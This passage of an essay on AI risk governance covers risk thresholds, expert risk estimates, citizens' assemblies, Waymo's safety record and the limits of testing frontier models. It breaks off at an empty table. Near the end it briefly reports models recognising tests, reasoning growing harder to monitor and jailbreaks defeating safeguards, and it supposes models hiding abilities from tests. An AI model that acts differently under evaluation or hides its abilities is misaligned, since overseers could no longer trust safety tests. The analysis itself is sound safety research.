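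However, the test does not show that people lack real opinions. Respondents could only rank messages against one another, so the message in last place may still have persuaded many of them. The subject also mattered more than the phrasing, and messages about jobs and children scored well however the researchers worded them. Phrasing still had some effect, since one unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the average for the whole mental health theme. A high score does not necessarily translate into political pressure. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

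Defenders of the polls can also point out that people keep their main preferences when a question offers a serious alternative. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, reports a poll in which 1,007 likely voters had to choose between policies, and mandatory safety standards beat every alternative. The institute works on AI risk and wrote the options, but the Fox News question about China and the Quinnipiac question about slower development support the same conclusion. People may also care about AI safety without naming it as one of the country's main problems, just as few would vote to abolish restaurant hygiene inspections even though they wouldn't name hygiene as a main problem.

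Polls are much less informative about what people would give up. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37% supported a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23% if it would add $5 to their monthly energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50. These questions changed the terms as well as the wording, so the drop shows how quickly opinion can move once a cost is personal. Questions that include "even if it slows down AI development" mention a cost that most respondents would hardly notice, whereas a delayed cancer drug might change some minds. Public deliberation, in which people hear evidence and argue before they answer, suits questions about such trade-offs better than a telephone poll.

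## How much risk is acceptable, and who decides

Most people want someone outside the AI companies to check AI systems, but that checker needs to know how much risk is acceptable. Aviation, nuclear power and heavy industry have numerical limits on risk, while AI has no agreed equivalent. The EU's Code of Practice tells companies to define their own risk tiers, and companies' frameworks mostly describe what AI systems can do rather than how likely they are to cause harm. Agreeing on a number first requires settling whether AI's risks can be estimated well enough for a limit to be meaningful, and who has the right to set it.

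### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A *risk threshold* is a limit on the probability and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example that the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. A capability threshold concerns only what a model can do, but risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can get access to it and how well society has prepared. A model that can explain how to make a nerve agent is much less dangerous if only a few vetted chemists can use it.

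Developers rely on capability thresholds because they can test for an ability more easily than they can estimate the chance of an attack. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that this is still the most common practice. Koessler and colleagues recommend using a risk threshold to set the capability threshold:

1. Decide how much risk is acceptable.
2. Build a *risk model*, which traces the steps from an ability to a harm.
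3. Find the level of ability at which the estimated risk would pass the limit, and the safeguards that would bring it back down.
4. Test models for that ability, and require the safeguards once a model has it.

Suppose a regulator decides that a new model may add at most one in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people, and expects about ten groups a year to attempt one. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by no more than one in 100,000, and the regulator would set the capability threshold at the level of help that causes that rise. If filters and identity checks kept nine of the ten groups away from the model, it could raise the remaining group's chance by up to one in 10,000 and stay within the limit. These figures are invented, but a company makes the same kind of assumptions when it calls an ability too dangerous, whether or not it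 writes them down.

Risk thresholds also put different dangers into the same units. Without them, a company may unknowingly guard against a small biological risk more strictly than against a large cyber risk. Setting a limit before testing also makes it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk was found is acceptable. This is partly why Stelling and colleagues, who found companies weak on defining acceptable risk, want each company to state a maximum probability and severity of harm separately from its capability triggers.

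A limit on added risk needs a baseline, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that developers use inconsistent ones. Koessler and colleagues warn against including the models that rivals will probably release in the baseline, because every company could then behave recklessly on the grounds that the others will. They also want the increase stated in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

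### Limits in older industries

Koessler and colleagues report the aviation and nuclear limits below. The other limits come from *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), in which the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains how it makes decisions.

| Activity | What the limit covers | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | Failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing | One in a billion per flight-hour |
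| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| UK industry | Death of an individual | Unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million for both |
| UK major industrial sites | One accident that kills 50 people or more | Intolerable above 1 in 5,000 a year |

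The aviation limit is very strict. An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year for 30 years spends 90,000 hours in the air, so at the limit such a failure would occur about once every 11,000 aircraft lifetimes.

HSE calls risks between its two levels for individuals "tolerable". People accept such risks in return for jobs, electricity or convenience, provided that the operator has made them "as low as reasonably practicable". An operator can usually refuse a further safeguard only if its cost would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The framework combines two moral ideas by protecting each person from risks above the upper limit, however much everyone else would gain, and weighing costs against benefits in the tolerable region.

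Regulators apply these numbers less strictly than the table suggests. HSE describes its figures as guidelines to be interpreted with common sense, and the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) does not require operators to use its numerical targets. HSE normally expects companies to follow established good practice whatever the estimated risk. Public concern can also lead to stricter rules even when the estimated risk is low. In 1993 four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay, on England's south coast. The historical risk of death from such activities was low, but the public wanted providers licensed, and licensing rules took effect in 1996.

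HSE derived its 50-death limit from a political decision. Officials had studied the danger that industrial plants on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, posed to people nearby. Parliament discussed their reports and, after improvements to the plants, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. The limits for nuclear power have a similar history. According to *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*, HSE published tolerable levels of risk in 1988 because the public inquiry into a proposed power station, Sizewell B, had asked for them.

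Other countries and industries have made very different choices. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Part of this range reflects how strongly regulators want to avoid large accidents. Under the Dutch nuclear rule, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be 100 times less likely. Limits also depend on how many dangers they cover. American regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch, then replaced these limits with a single one of 100 in a million for all three combined. Separate AI limits for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control would each have to be stricter than one limit for everything.

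### What a panel of AI experts expects

Comparing AI with these limits requires an estimate of its risk. The largest recent attempt to compare AI's dangers one by one is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It is a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then change their answers. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of its 272 experts, who came from 37 countries, finished all three. Panel members needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantive research contributions, and 79% came from Europe or North America.

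The study divided AI's dangers into 24 risks. For each risk within their expertise, panel members spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. They did this once assuming "business as usual", with no additional measures against AI risks, and once assuming that governments and companies take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

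Under business as usual, the panel's average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest for dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, at 21.5%, and for weapons and cyberattacks, at 21%. With precautions, five risks stayed above 10%:

- dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm, at 12% each
- inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power, at 11% each

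All 24 remained at 5% or more. The panel expected precautions to help most against competition between developers, where the figure fell from about 17% to 7%.

As Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, these percentages are averages of what people believe, not measured frequencies. They also point out that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than experienced forecasters do. People who worry about AI may also have been more willing to take part. The 10% line is arbitrary, and small changes to the definitions could move a risk across it. The average for false information was 12.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.9% to 18.1%.

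"Catastrophic" also covers very different events: more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or the collapse of democratic institutions. A cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would count, so the results do not mean that experts see a 10% chance of a million deaths from each of 18 causes. The percentages also can't be added together, because one disaster could belong to several categories.

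The panel also rated how vulnerable seven groups were to each risk and how responsible they were for addressing it. It rated users and other affected people, such as employees subject to an AI's decisions, as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk, but gave affected people only minimal to moderate responsibility for most of them. The panel gave the main responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. It rated developers as only moderately to highly vulnerable, mainly through lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputation.

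In other industries, it is also normal for the people at risk to depend on others for their safety, as airline passengers depend on engineers and regulators to prevent crashes. But Saeri and colleagues argue that enforceable standards and liability rules give those engineers strong reasons to protect passengers, and that comparable rules for AI are missing or only beginning. A developer that slows down to make a model safer bears the whole cost but gets only a small part of the benefit.

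### A worked comparison

Saeri and colleagues write that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. The British limits provide a way to test this claim. Suppose AI creates a 10% chance, over five years, of one event that kills a million people. This scenario is not one of the study's findings.

If the risk is the same every year, a 90% chance of getting through five years without the event means a yearly risk of 1 − 0.9<sup>1/5</sup>, or about 2.1%. With a million deaths per event, the average is about 21,000 deaths a year. For each of the roughly 8.3 billion people alive, that is a yearly risk of death of about 2.5 in a million.

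| British yardstick | Limit per year | The supposed AI risk | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk to an individual member of the public | Unacceptable above 100 in a million; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million | 2.5 in a million | Tolerable, if as low as reasonably practicable |
| An accident that kills 50 or more | Intolerable above 1 in 5,000 | About 1 in 48 | Intolerable, at about 100 times the limit |

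By the first measure, the risk is 40 times smaller than the most HSE would let an industry impose on a member of the public. By the second, it is about 100 times too high, even though HSE set that limit for accidents that kill as few as 50 people and the hypothetical event would kill a million.

The verdicts differ because the individual measure spreads the deaths over everyone exposed, so an event looks safer the more people it could reach. If an equally likely event also killed a million people, but could only kill people in one particular country of ten million, each inhabitant would face a yearly risk of about 1 in 480, about 20 times the individual limit.

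For AI catastrophes the second yardstick is the better guide, because people object to a disaster on this scale for reasons that an average does not reflect, such as the collapse of hospitals or food supplies. HSE accepts that society may reject a risk even when the average risk to each person is low. But the second yardstick is still a poor fit, because HSE designed it for single industrial sites and warns that it may not suit even burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums. The risk assumed here comes from a worldwide industry. Dividing it equally among ten developers would still leave each about ten times over the limit.

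A supporter of rapid development could reply that AI may bring far greater benefits than a chemical plant. Under HSE's framework, benefits do not normally justify a risk in the unacceptable region, although exceptions can be made for exceptional reasons. Someone who believes AI will soon cure major diseases might claim such an exception, but would then have to persuade the people who bear the risk, many of whom expect little benefit.

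### Whether the estimates are too uncertain

The main objection to numerical limits is that nobody can estimate AI's risks reliably. There have been few accidents to learn from, and the worst dangers may be ones that nobody has thought of. Researchers still have a poor understanding of why models fail. The relevant knowledge is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence about terrorists and weak points in society. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found wide agreement among 166 experts that the lack of reliable methods makes risk thresholds hard to set and apply.

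A rough estimate is enough for some decisions. The supposed event has a five-year probability of 10%, while HSE's limit for 50 deaths would allow about 0.1%. Even if a panel had overestimated the probability tenfold, the event would still exceed the limit, but that conclusion is less certain if the error was larger. Saeri and colleagues cite tournaments in which forecasters gave AI a 0.01% to 0.35% chance of causing a far larger catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths, by 2030. That range includes 0.1%, although an event that kills a million people should be more likely than one that kills 800 million.

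A company that releases a model has judged some chance of disaster acceptable, even if it refuses to name a number. Without a stated limit, nobody else can see how large a chance it accepted. When the risk is very uncertain, a regulator can set a lower limit to leave a margin for error, particularly for irreversible harms.

Specialists from the nuclear and aviation industries discussed the problem with AI developers and officials at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, published an account of the talks under the same title as the 2024 paper, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Some participants doubted that precise limits could work for systems that are new, constantly changing and open to any use. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when its regulators began to discuss thresholds. That is a good reason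 to start discussing them for AI, but a nuclear reactor, unlike an AI system, has one main purpose and a fixed design, so estimates of AI risk may not improve as quickly.

More seriously, a limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. If the limit is one in 10,000, a company's staff may find an argument for one in 20,000, and an outsider would struggle to refute it. Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting the estimate into steps and giving each to a different assessor. For a biological attack, one person would estimate the chance that a group thinks of a workable plan, another the chance that it acquires the pathogen, and others the chances that it grows, prepares and releases the pathogen. No single assessor would then know which answer keeps the total under the limit. Independent assessors would help too, though they would need access to the company's evidence.

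Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not yet determine them. Exceeding a threshold could oblige a company to tell its board or a regulator, or to run deeper tests. The experts in the later survey were evenly balanced on a strict rule against releasing a model above a risk threshold, but agreed strongly that such a model needs further scrutiny. The objection therefore holds against an automatic rule based on a single estimate, but not against requiring companies to explain their decisions against a public limit, which is closer to how HSE uses its figures.

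### Companies, regulators or legislatures

Companies largely make the decision now, although they profit from a release and other people bear most of the harm if it goes wrong. Schuett and colleagues asked who should set thresholds of all kinds, on a scale from −2 for strong disagreement to 2 for strong agreement:

| Who should set thresholds | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, researchers, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
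| Governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Companies alone for now, governments later | −1.03 |
| Companies alone | −1.43 |

The statement that conflicts of interest can influence the process scored 1.54, the second-highest agreement among 98 statements. Private-sector respondents were slightly against basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds, while the rest were in favour. The researchers drew many of the experts from the OECD's network in autumn 2024. They did not directly ask whether thresholds were a good idea, so the survey is better evidence of whom these experts distrust than of how much they want numerical limits.

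Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to decide how much risk is acceptable, because they answer to the public and do not profit from the release. Regulators could also combine a company's test results with secret intelligence. But to enforce a limit, they would have to check every risk estimate and perhaps produce their own, which would be hard for an office as understaffed as the EU's. Regulators also have no special insight into how to weigh a cure against a small chance of a pandemic.

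A legislature can weigh benefits against dangers, and voters can remove its members. Canvey Island shows that elected politicians can decide whether a particular risk is tolerable when officials give them a well-researched estimate. But when California's legislators defined a catastrophic risk, they specified how much harm would count, not what chance of that harm was acceptable. Any politician has reason to avoid naming an acceptable chance of mass death, because opponents would quote it after the first disaster.

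### What happens when citizens deliberate

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, usually chosen at random to resemble the population, who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* argues that assemblies are exceptionally well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept in pursuit of those values. Assemblies are slow, which helps with that task but would be a handicap in an emergency.

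The experts in Schuett and colleagues' survey were less enthusiastic, rating input from the general public 0.66 on average, below input from the people most affected (1.04) and from academic institutions (1.43). Some worried that the public lacks the technical knowledge to contribute. The survey's own public consultation could not test this worry, because its 45 participants chose to take part, commented online and did not deliberate together.

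Britain has tried public deliberation on particular AI tools. In May and June 2025 the innovation charity Nesta brought together 144 people from across the country for 18 workshops, half online and half in person, to assess a government AI tool called Consult. It also ran a process for another tool, Magic Notes. Nesta reports that the developers of both tools accepted all the public's recommendations, and that taking part made people more trusting of AI in public services. Ordinary people can evidently give developers usable advice. But developers lose little by accepting safeguards for an office tool, and would find it much harder to accept a recommendation to withhold a model worth billions.

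Other groups have considered how to govern AI in general. The People's Panel on AI, which met in Britain in 2023, recommended a global governing body and a British system that gives citizens a central role in decisions (Connected by Data, 2024). Participants in public dialogues run by ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme, wanted each sector to have independent regulators that include members of the public. Opinion polls show much less agreement about who should oversee AI, so discussion may help people agree. But people who have just spent days deliberating may also favour public deliberation more than others do.

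In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland drew up 20 proposals, which appear with a survey of 734 people in EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). EPFL AI Center's summary, *AI, good servant, bad master*, describes heavy use of AI alongside serious worries about cyberattacks, deepfakes and privacy. In Ireland, a parliamentary committee recommended a national assembly on AI in June 2026, according to *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a statement from Fine Gael, one of the country's main parties. A report described in the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* makes a similar recommendation for Britain, but it draws on a one-day meeting of 99 stakeholders, not a random sample of the public.

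None of these groups appears to have set a numerical limit on catastrophic risk. An assembly could set one without estimating any probabilities itself. Specialists could describe an event that kills a million people, explain what a yearly chance of one in 1,000 or one in 100,000 means, and list the medicines or jobs that a stricter limit might delay. The members would then choose the highest yearly chance they would accept and give their reasons. A legislature could adopt or amend the figure, and regulators could use it to work out capability thresholds. The members' choice would probably depend on how the specialists described the benefits, so the organisers would need speakers who disagree about those benefits.

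## What evidence would show that an AI system is safe

A limit on risk is useful only if someone can check whether a system stays within it. Driverless cars are among the easiest AI systems to check, because companies must report their crashes, which can be compared with those of human drivers on the same streets. Engineers, regulators and the public have judged the same cars on different evidence.

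### Waymo's crash record

Cars run by Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo estimates that average local drivers would have been in about 1,020 crashes with injuries over that distance. Its cars were in about 180, or 82% fewer.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
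|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The figures include crashes that other drivers caused, and injuries to people outside the Waymo car, such as pedestrians and cyclists.

The human figures take more work. The method, which Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, also applied to the first 56.7 million miles, has four main steps:

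1. Take police crash records and official mileage estimates for the areas where the robotaxis operate. Keep only passenger vehicles, and leave out freeways.
2. Count crashed vehicles, not crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver crashed after 100. Comparing Waymo's crashed cars with the number of human crashes would make Waymo look almost twice as dangerous as it is.
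3. Add the crashes that nobody reported. Federal researchers estimate that police never hear about 32% of crashes with injuries, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for them.
4. Give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. Busy city centres have more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs, so a plain city average would be unfair to a taxi service.

The third step, which adjusts for under-reporting, deserves suspicion because it raises the injury crash rate for human drivers. Without it, that rate would still be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's cars would have about 74% fewer injury crashes. The airbag comparison includes no such adjustment and also shows an 82% reduction. The adjustment therefore explains little of the difference between Waymo's cars and human drivers.

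### Doubts about the comparison

Waymo is judging its own product, although it publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, separately studied about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Its researchers read the companies' crash reports and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. An opened airbag was enough for a crash to count, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene was not. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

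The two analyses nearly agree on injuries, but their results for individual cities vary more. Waymo reports its largest reduction in injury crashes, 90%, in San Francisco. IIHS found 35% fewer crashes of all kinds there, and 4% more in Austin, where the cars had driven few miles. The analyses cover different periods and types of crash, and Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent judgements about which crashes are reportable may explain the San Francisco figure.

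Another criticism is that human driving is too low a standard, or a "way too low" bar in the words of Streetsblog's headline. The average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. In its tests of collision avoidance, Waymo compares its software with an imagined driver who is sober and watching the road. It cannot do the same with crash rates, because nobody records how many miles such drivers cover. It can compare its cars with other new vehicles, which have better safety equipment than old ones. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, led by the insurer Swiss Re, found 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo's cars than for all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than for recent models, so newer cars explain little of the gap.

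Comparing self-driving cars with a different group of drivers can change the result. Impact NYC concluded that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than New York's taxis and other for-hire cars, but a significantly higher rate of crashes with serious injury or death. Miller (2026), writing in the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, rejects that finding as wrong. Waymo's own figures imply about three such crashes, compared with 58 expected from average local drivers. Chance could not plausibly explain that gap, but three crashes are too few for a precise comparison with professional drivers, who may be safer than average.

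This evidence applies only to Waymo's cars. IIHS could not calculate crash rates for Waymo's rivals because, unlike Waymo, they do not volunteer their driverless mileage. As a result, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), the field has no common way to compare safety claims.

### Why California banned the cars from freeways

On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three had driven into a closed construction zone on Highway 101, and another had apparently tried to get round highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that similar incidents in May had led to restrictions and corrective measures. In June Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars to stop them entering such zones.

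Waymo replied that the incidents on Highway 101 had caused no collisions or injuries (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It still paused freeway rides in every city that had them, its second halt in California that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Carscoops reported later in November that Waymo had issued two more safety recalls in one day, one of them for a problem it could not yet fix.

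The ban is consistent with the crash record. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways because its cars have driven too few miles on them, and crash counts don't include cases where a car passes a road worker without hitting anyone. The department acted because a known fault had come back after an attempted repair, and people were standing in the cars' path. An engineer doing a hazard analysis would have shared this concern, since a good average can hide a dangerous response to one uncommon situation.

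A regulator can also give a single incident too much weight. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, argues in a statement reported by Smart Cities Dive that officials should judge robotaxis by data from millions of miles, not by one viral video. His argument is strong for letting them operate on city streets but weaker for allowing them on freeways now, because nobody has comparable freeway data and the fault occurred repeatedly.

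Before each software release, Waymo judges whether its cars are safe enough, using a safety case and tests against preset criteria. It uses crash statistics only later, to check whether that judgement was sound.

For the public, trust seems to matter more than either kind of evidence. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) sorted 5,255 American adults from a Pew survey into four groups by their views of AI's risks. The most alarmed group made up 29%. People who worried more about AI also saw speeding, drunk driving and other local dangers as more serious. But whether they thought AI drives better than people was linked to their trust in AI, not to how much they worried. A company's crash figures may therefore do little to persuade people who distrust the company, although the survey did not test this.

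Adkins complains that Americans expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause (GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*). There were 36,640 such deaths in 2025. One reason for the double standard is that other road users never agreed to take part in a trial. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* sets out the argument that a drug company cannot escape the rules on trials by pointing out that cancer patients would have died anyway. Waymo cites a RAND calculation that introducing driverless cars when they are slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting until they are much safer. This is a good argument about total deaths, but it doesn't answer the objection about consent.

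### How many miles are enough

Waymo's cars have driven far enough for their injury rate to be compared with that of human drivers, but not their death rate, because deaths are much rarer. A simple statistical calculation gives the distance they would have to drive to compare deaths.

Suppose a system has the same small chance *p* of failing in each trial. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. By convention, statisticians look for the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

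(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Because 3/*n* is an upper bound, the true rate could be far lower.

Take an American human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that driverless cars are at least as safe, a company would need 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a single death. Every death raises the requirement:

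| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate no worse than 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 5 | 965 million |

In June 2026, Waymo's total was just short of the table's first line, but the company does not report deaths separately. Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless car safety, told The New Republic in *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that the cars need to cover a billion miles before anyone knows how they compare with human drivers on deaths. The table supports a figure of that size. Human drivers would be expected to cause about 11 deaths in a billion miles, so a fleet with five or fewer would pass. The national death rate includes rural roads and freeways, so it is an imperfect standard for taxis on city streets.

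A company can collect the evidence for this calculation only by putting the cars on the road. *Driving to safety*, a 2016 paper that Schneier cites, therefore argues that developers need ways to demonstrate safety other than side-by-side comparisons.

The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the trials resemble future use, that the system stays the same, and that someone notices every failure. Waymo's record meets the last assumption fairly well because the cars carry sensors and the law requires reports. It meets the second less well because Waymo pools crashes from successive software versions. A good record from older versions could therefore hide a fault in the latest one.

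### Why the method transfers badly to frontier models

If a developer sends a model 10,000 test prompts and gets no dangerous answers, the failure rate is probably below 3 in 10,000, by the 3/*n* rule. At that rate, a billion users sending one prompt each could still get up to 300,000 dangerous answers. To be confident of no more than one, the developer would need to test about three billion prompts without getting a dangerous answer.

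Even this calculation overstates the evidence for safety, because it is valid only if the test prompts are a random sample of real ones. If one real prompt in a million asks for help with a weapon, a random sample of 10,000 has only a 1% chance of including any. Testers therefore write dangerous prompts on purpose. The bound then applies only to prompts like theirs, and nobody knows how closely those resemble what users will send.

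A robotaxi company can limit where its cars go, and the cities in Waymo's analysis have hardly any snow. A general-purpose model has no such limits, and people can use it even in languages with little training text, where *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that models tend to be less safe. Scoring one reply at a time may also be the wrong way to test a model, because it could miss harm that builds up over many conversations. A 16-year-old died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which mentioned suicide 1,275 times across many separate chats.

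People rarely try to make cars crash, but they attack AI models every day. If a model fails once in 3,300 attempts, someone who makes 10,000 varied attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers also learn from each failure and share what works, so their chances are usually better. One public competition collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

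The worst harms are too rare and too severe for researchers to estimate their risk by counting cases. To show directly that a model gives a group less than a one in 10,000 chance of a successful biological attack, researchers would need about 30,000 groups to try and none to succeed. Instead, they use substitutes, such as written questions about laboratory work, and have to argue that a high score would mean real danger. They also have no baseline comparable to human drivers, because police have no records of how often people without AI have tried and failed to make such weapons.

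Finally, developers release new models every few months and change the safeguards in between, so the bound from last spring's 10,000 prompts applies only to the model tested then. A driverless car company can wait for years of crash data, but an AI model may be obsolete before anyone has collected enough.

Recent models also undermine the assumption that tests resemble real use. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (2026) records more signs that the model recognised tests. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models' reasoning is becoming harder to oversee.

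### What researchers agree on and what they dispute

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, by 29 researchers, reviews each stage of managing risk and lists 39 unsolved problems. It separates problems that researchers know how to approach from those on which they have not agreed on an answer.

| Type of problem | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers broadly agree on what is needed, but practice falls short | 12 | Considering how people will use a model, and with which tools, as well as what it can do |
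| Frontier AI does not fit established risk management | 19 | Turning test results into an estimate of risk |
| No scientific or technical consensus | 8 | Designing tests that stay valid as models improve |

The classification is one group's considered judgement rather than a survey of the field, and contributors did not have to endorse all of it. It still helps explain why the debate over testing is confusing. Some complaints about evaluations concern weaknesses that almost everyone accepts, while others concern questions on which specialists disagree.

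Tests of AI systems have serious, acknowledged weaknesses. Testers may underestimate what a model can do if they give it less computing time, fewer attempts or worse tools than later users will have. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can change the result, and developers often publish too little detail for others to repeat a test.

Researchers have no agreed way to predict real-world harm from laboratory results. Real tasks have vague goals and outcomes that are hard to measure, and most evaluations test one model alone, although products increasingly combine several. Trials with human participants are closer to real use, but they are slow and expensive, and a realistic trial of a dangerous skill could itself be a security risk. Researchers also disagree about how much access outside testers need to a model's inner workings, and the answer affects who should run the tests.

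There is also no agreement on how to make safeguards last. *Machine unlearning* is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. It suppresses the knowledge in most situations, but determined users can often bring it back. Developers can instead filter dangerous material out of the training data. Early evidence suggests that filtering can reliably keep a model from learning complex scientific subjects, though it works less well against simpler tendencies such as abusive language. If this evidence holds up, developers could argue that a model is safe without relying on counts of its failures, because a jailbreak cannot extract knowledge the model never had. A user or a search tool might still supply that knowledge.

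The largest category covers cases where frontier AI does not fit established methods, including some problems that driverless cars mostly avoid. Engineers in older industries know from years of operation how often a valve or an alarm fails, but many AI safeguards are too new to have that record. Public databases of AI incidents depend largely on voluntary reports and over-represent events that attracted attention. Developers publish little about how people use their models. Without a complete count of failures or a measure of use comparable to miles driven, nobody can calculate how often AI systems fail after release.

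### What imperfect tests are good for

A test can improve a decision without proving that a model is safe. One reason is that finding a dangerous ability is much stronger evidence than failing to find one. If testers get a model to break into a well-defended computer system, they have shown that it can. If they fail, a more skilled team might still succeed. When OpenAI decided in August 2026 to tighten security around Astra, it was enough that tests could not rule out this ability.

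An example with invented numbers shows how much a flawed test can contribute. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability. The developer's test flags 70% of models that have the ability and wrongly flags 10% of those that do not. The second column shows the results if models hide the ability so often that the test flags only 30% of those that have it.

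| Chance that the model is dangerous | Test catches 70% | Test catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 20% | 20% |
| After an alarm | 64% | 43% |
| After a clean result | 8% | 16% |

An alarm from even the weaker test is worth acting on, because it more than doubles the estimated danger. The developer could then add safeguards, restrict access or delay the release, and would lose some time and money if the alarm were false. But a clean result from the weaker test leaves the estimate almost unchanged. The finding that models increasingly recognise tests is therefore a much better reason to distrust clean results than to stop testing.

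Critics can reply that companies will still treat a passed test as proof of safety, and that a bad test may be worse than none if it leads to a release that caution would have prevented. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* similarly warns that fragile safeguards can create unjustified confidence. One remedy is the safety margin that the EU's Code of Practice requires, but the paper finds that companies often omit it. The critics are right about those companies, but abolishing the tests would also remove the warnings they provide, and competition would still push companies to release their models.

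Developers could also make a prediction before release and check it afterwards, as Waymo does with its crash record. A company might state how often it expects people to get past its biological filters, then publish what its monitoring found six months later. This approach cannot work for catastrophes, where one failure is too many, but it can work for the smaller failures that would have to come first, such as successful jailbreaks, which are common enough to count. A record of accurate forecasts would give outsiders a better reason to believe a developer's next forecast than 10,000 test prompts without a failure could.

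## Who checks AI systems, and who can stop a release

A developer's forecasts and test results are more convincing if someone outside the company can check them. Those outsiders might only advise the company, or they might be able to forbid a release. In 2026 American politicians and companies tried or proposed almost every arrangement in between.

### Five kinds of checker

The table starts with the option that gives outsiders the least power.

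| Who checks | Who pays | What they see | What happens after a failed test |
|---|---|---|---|
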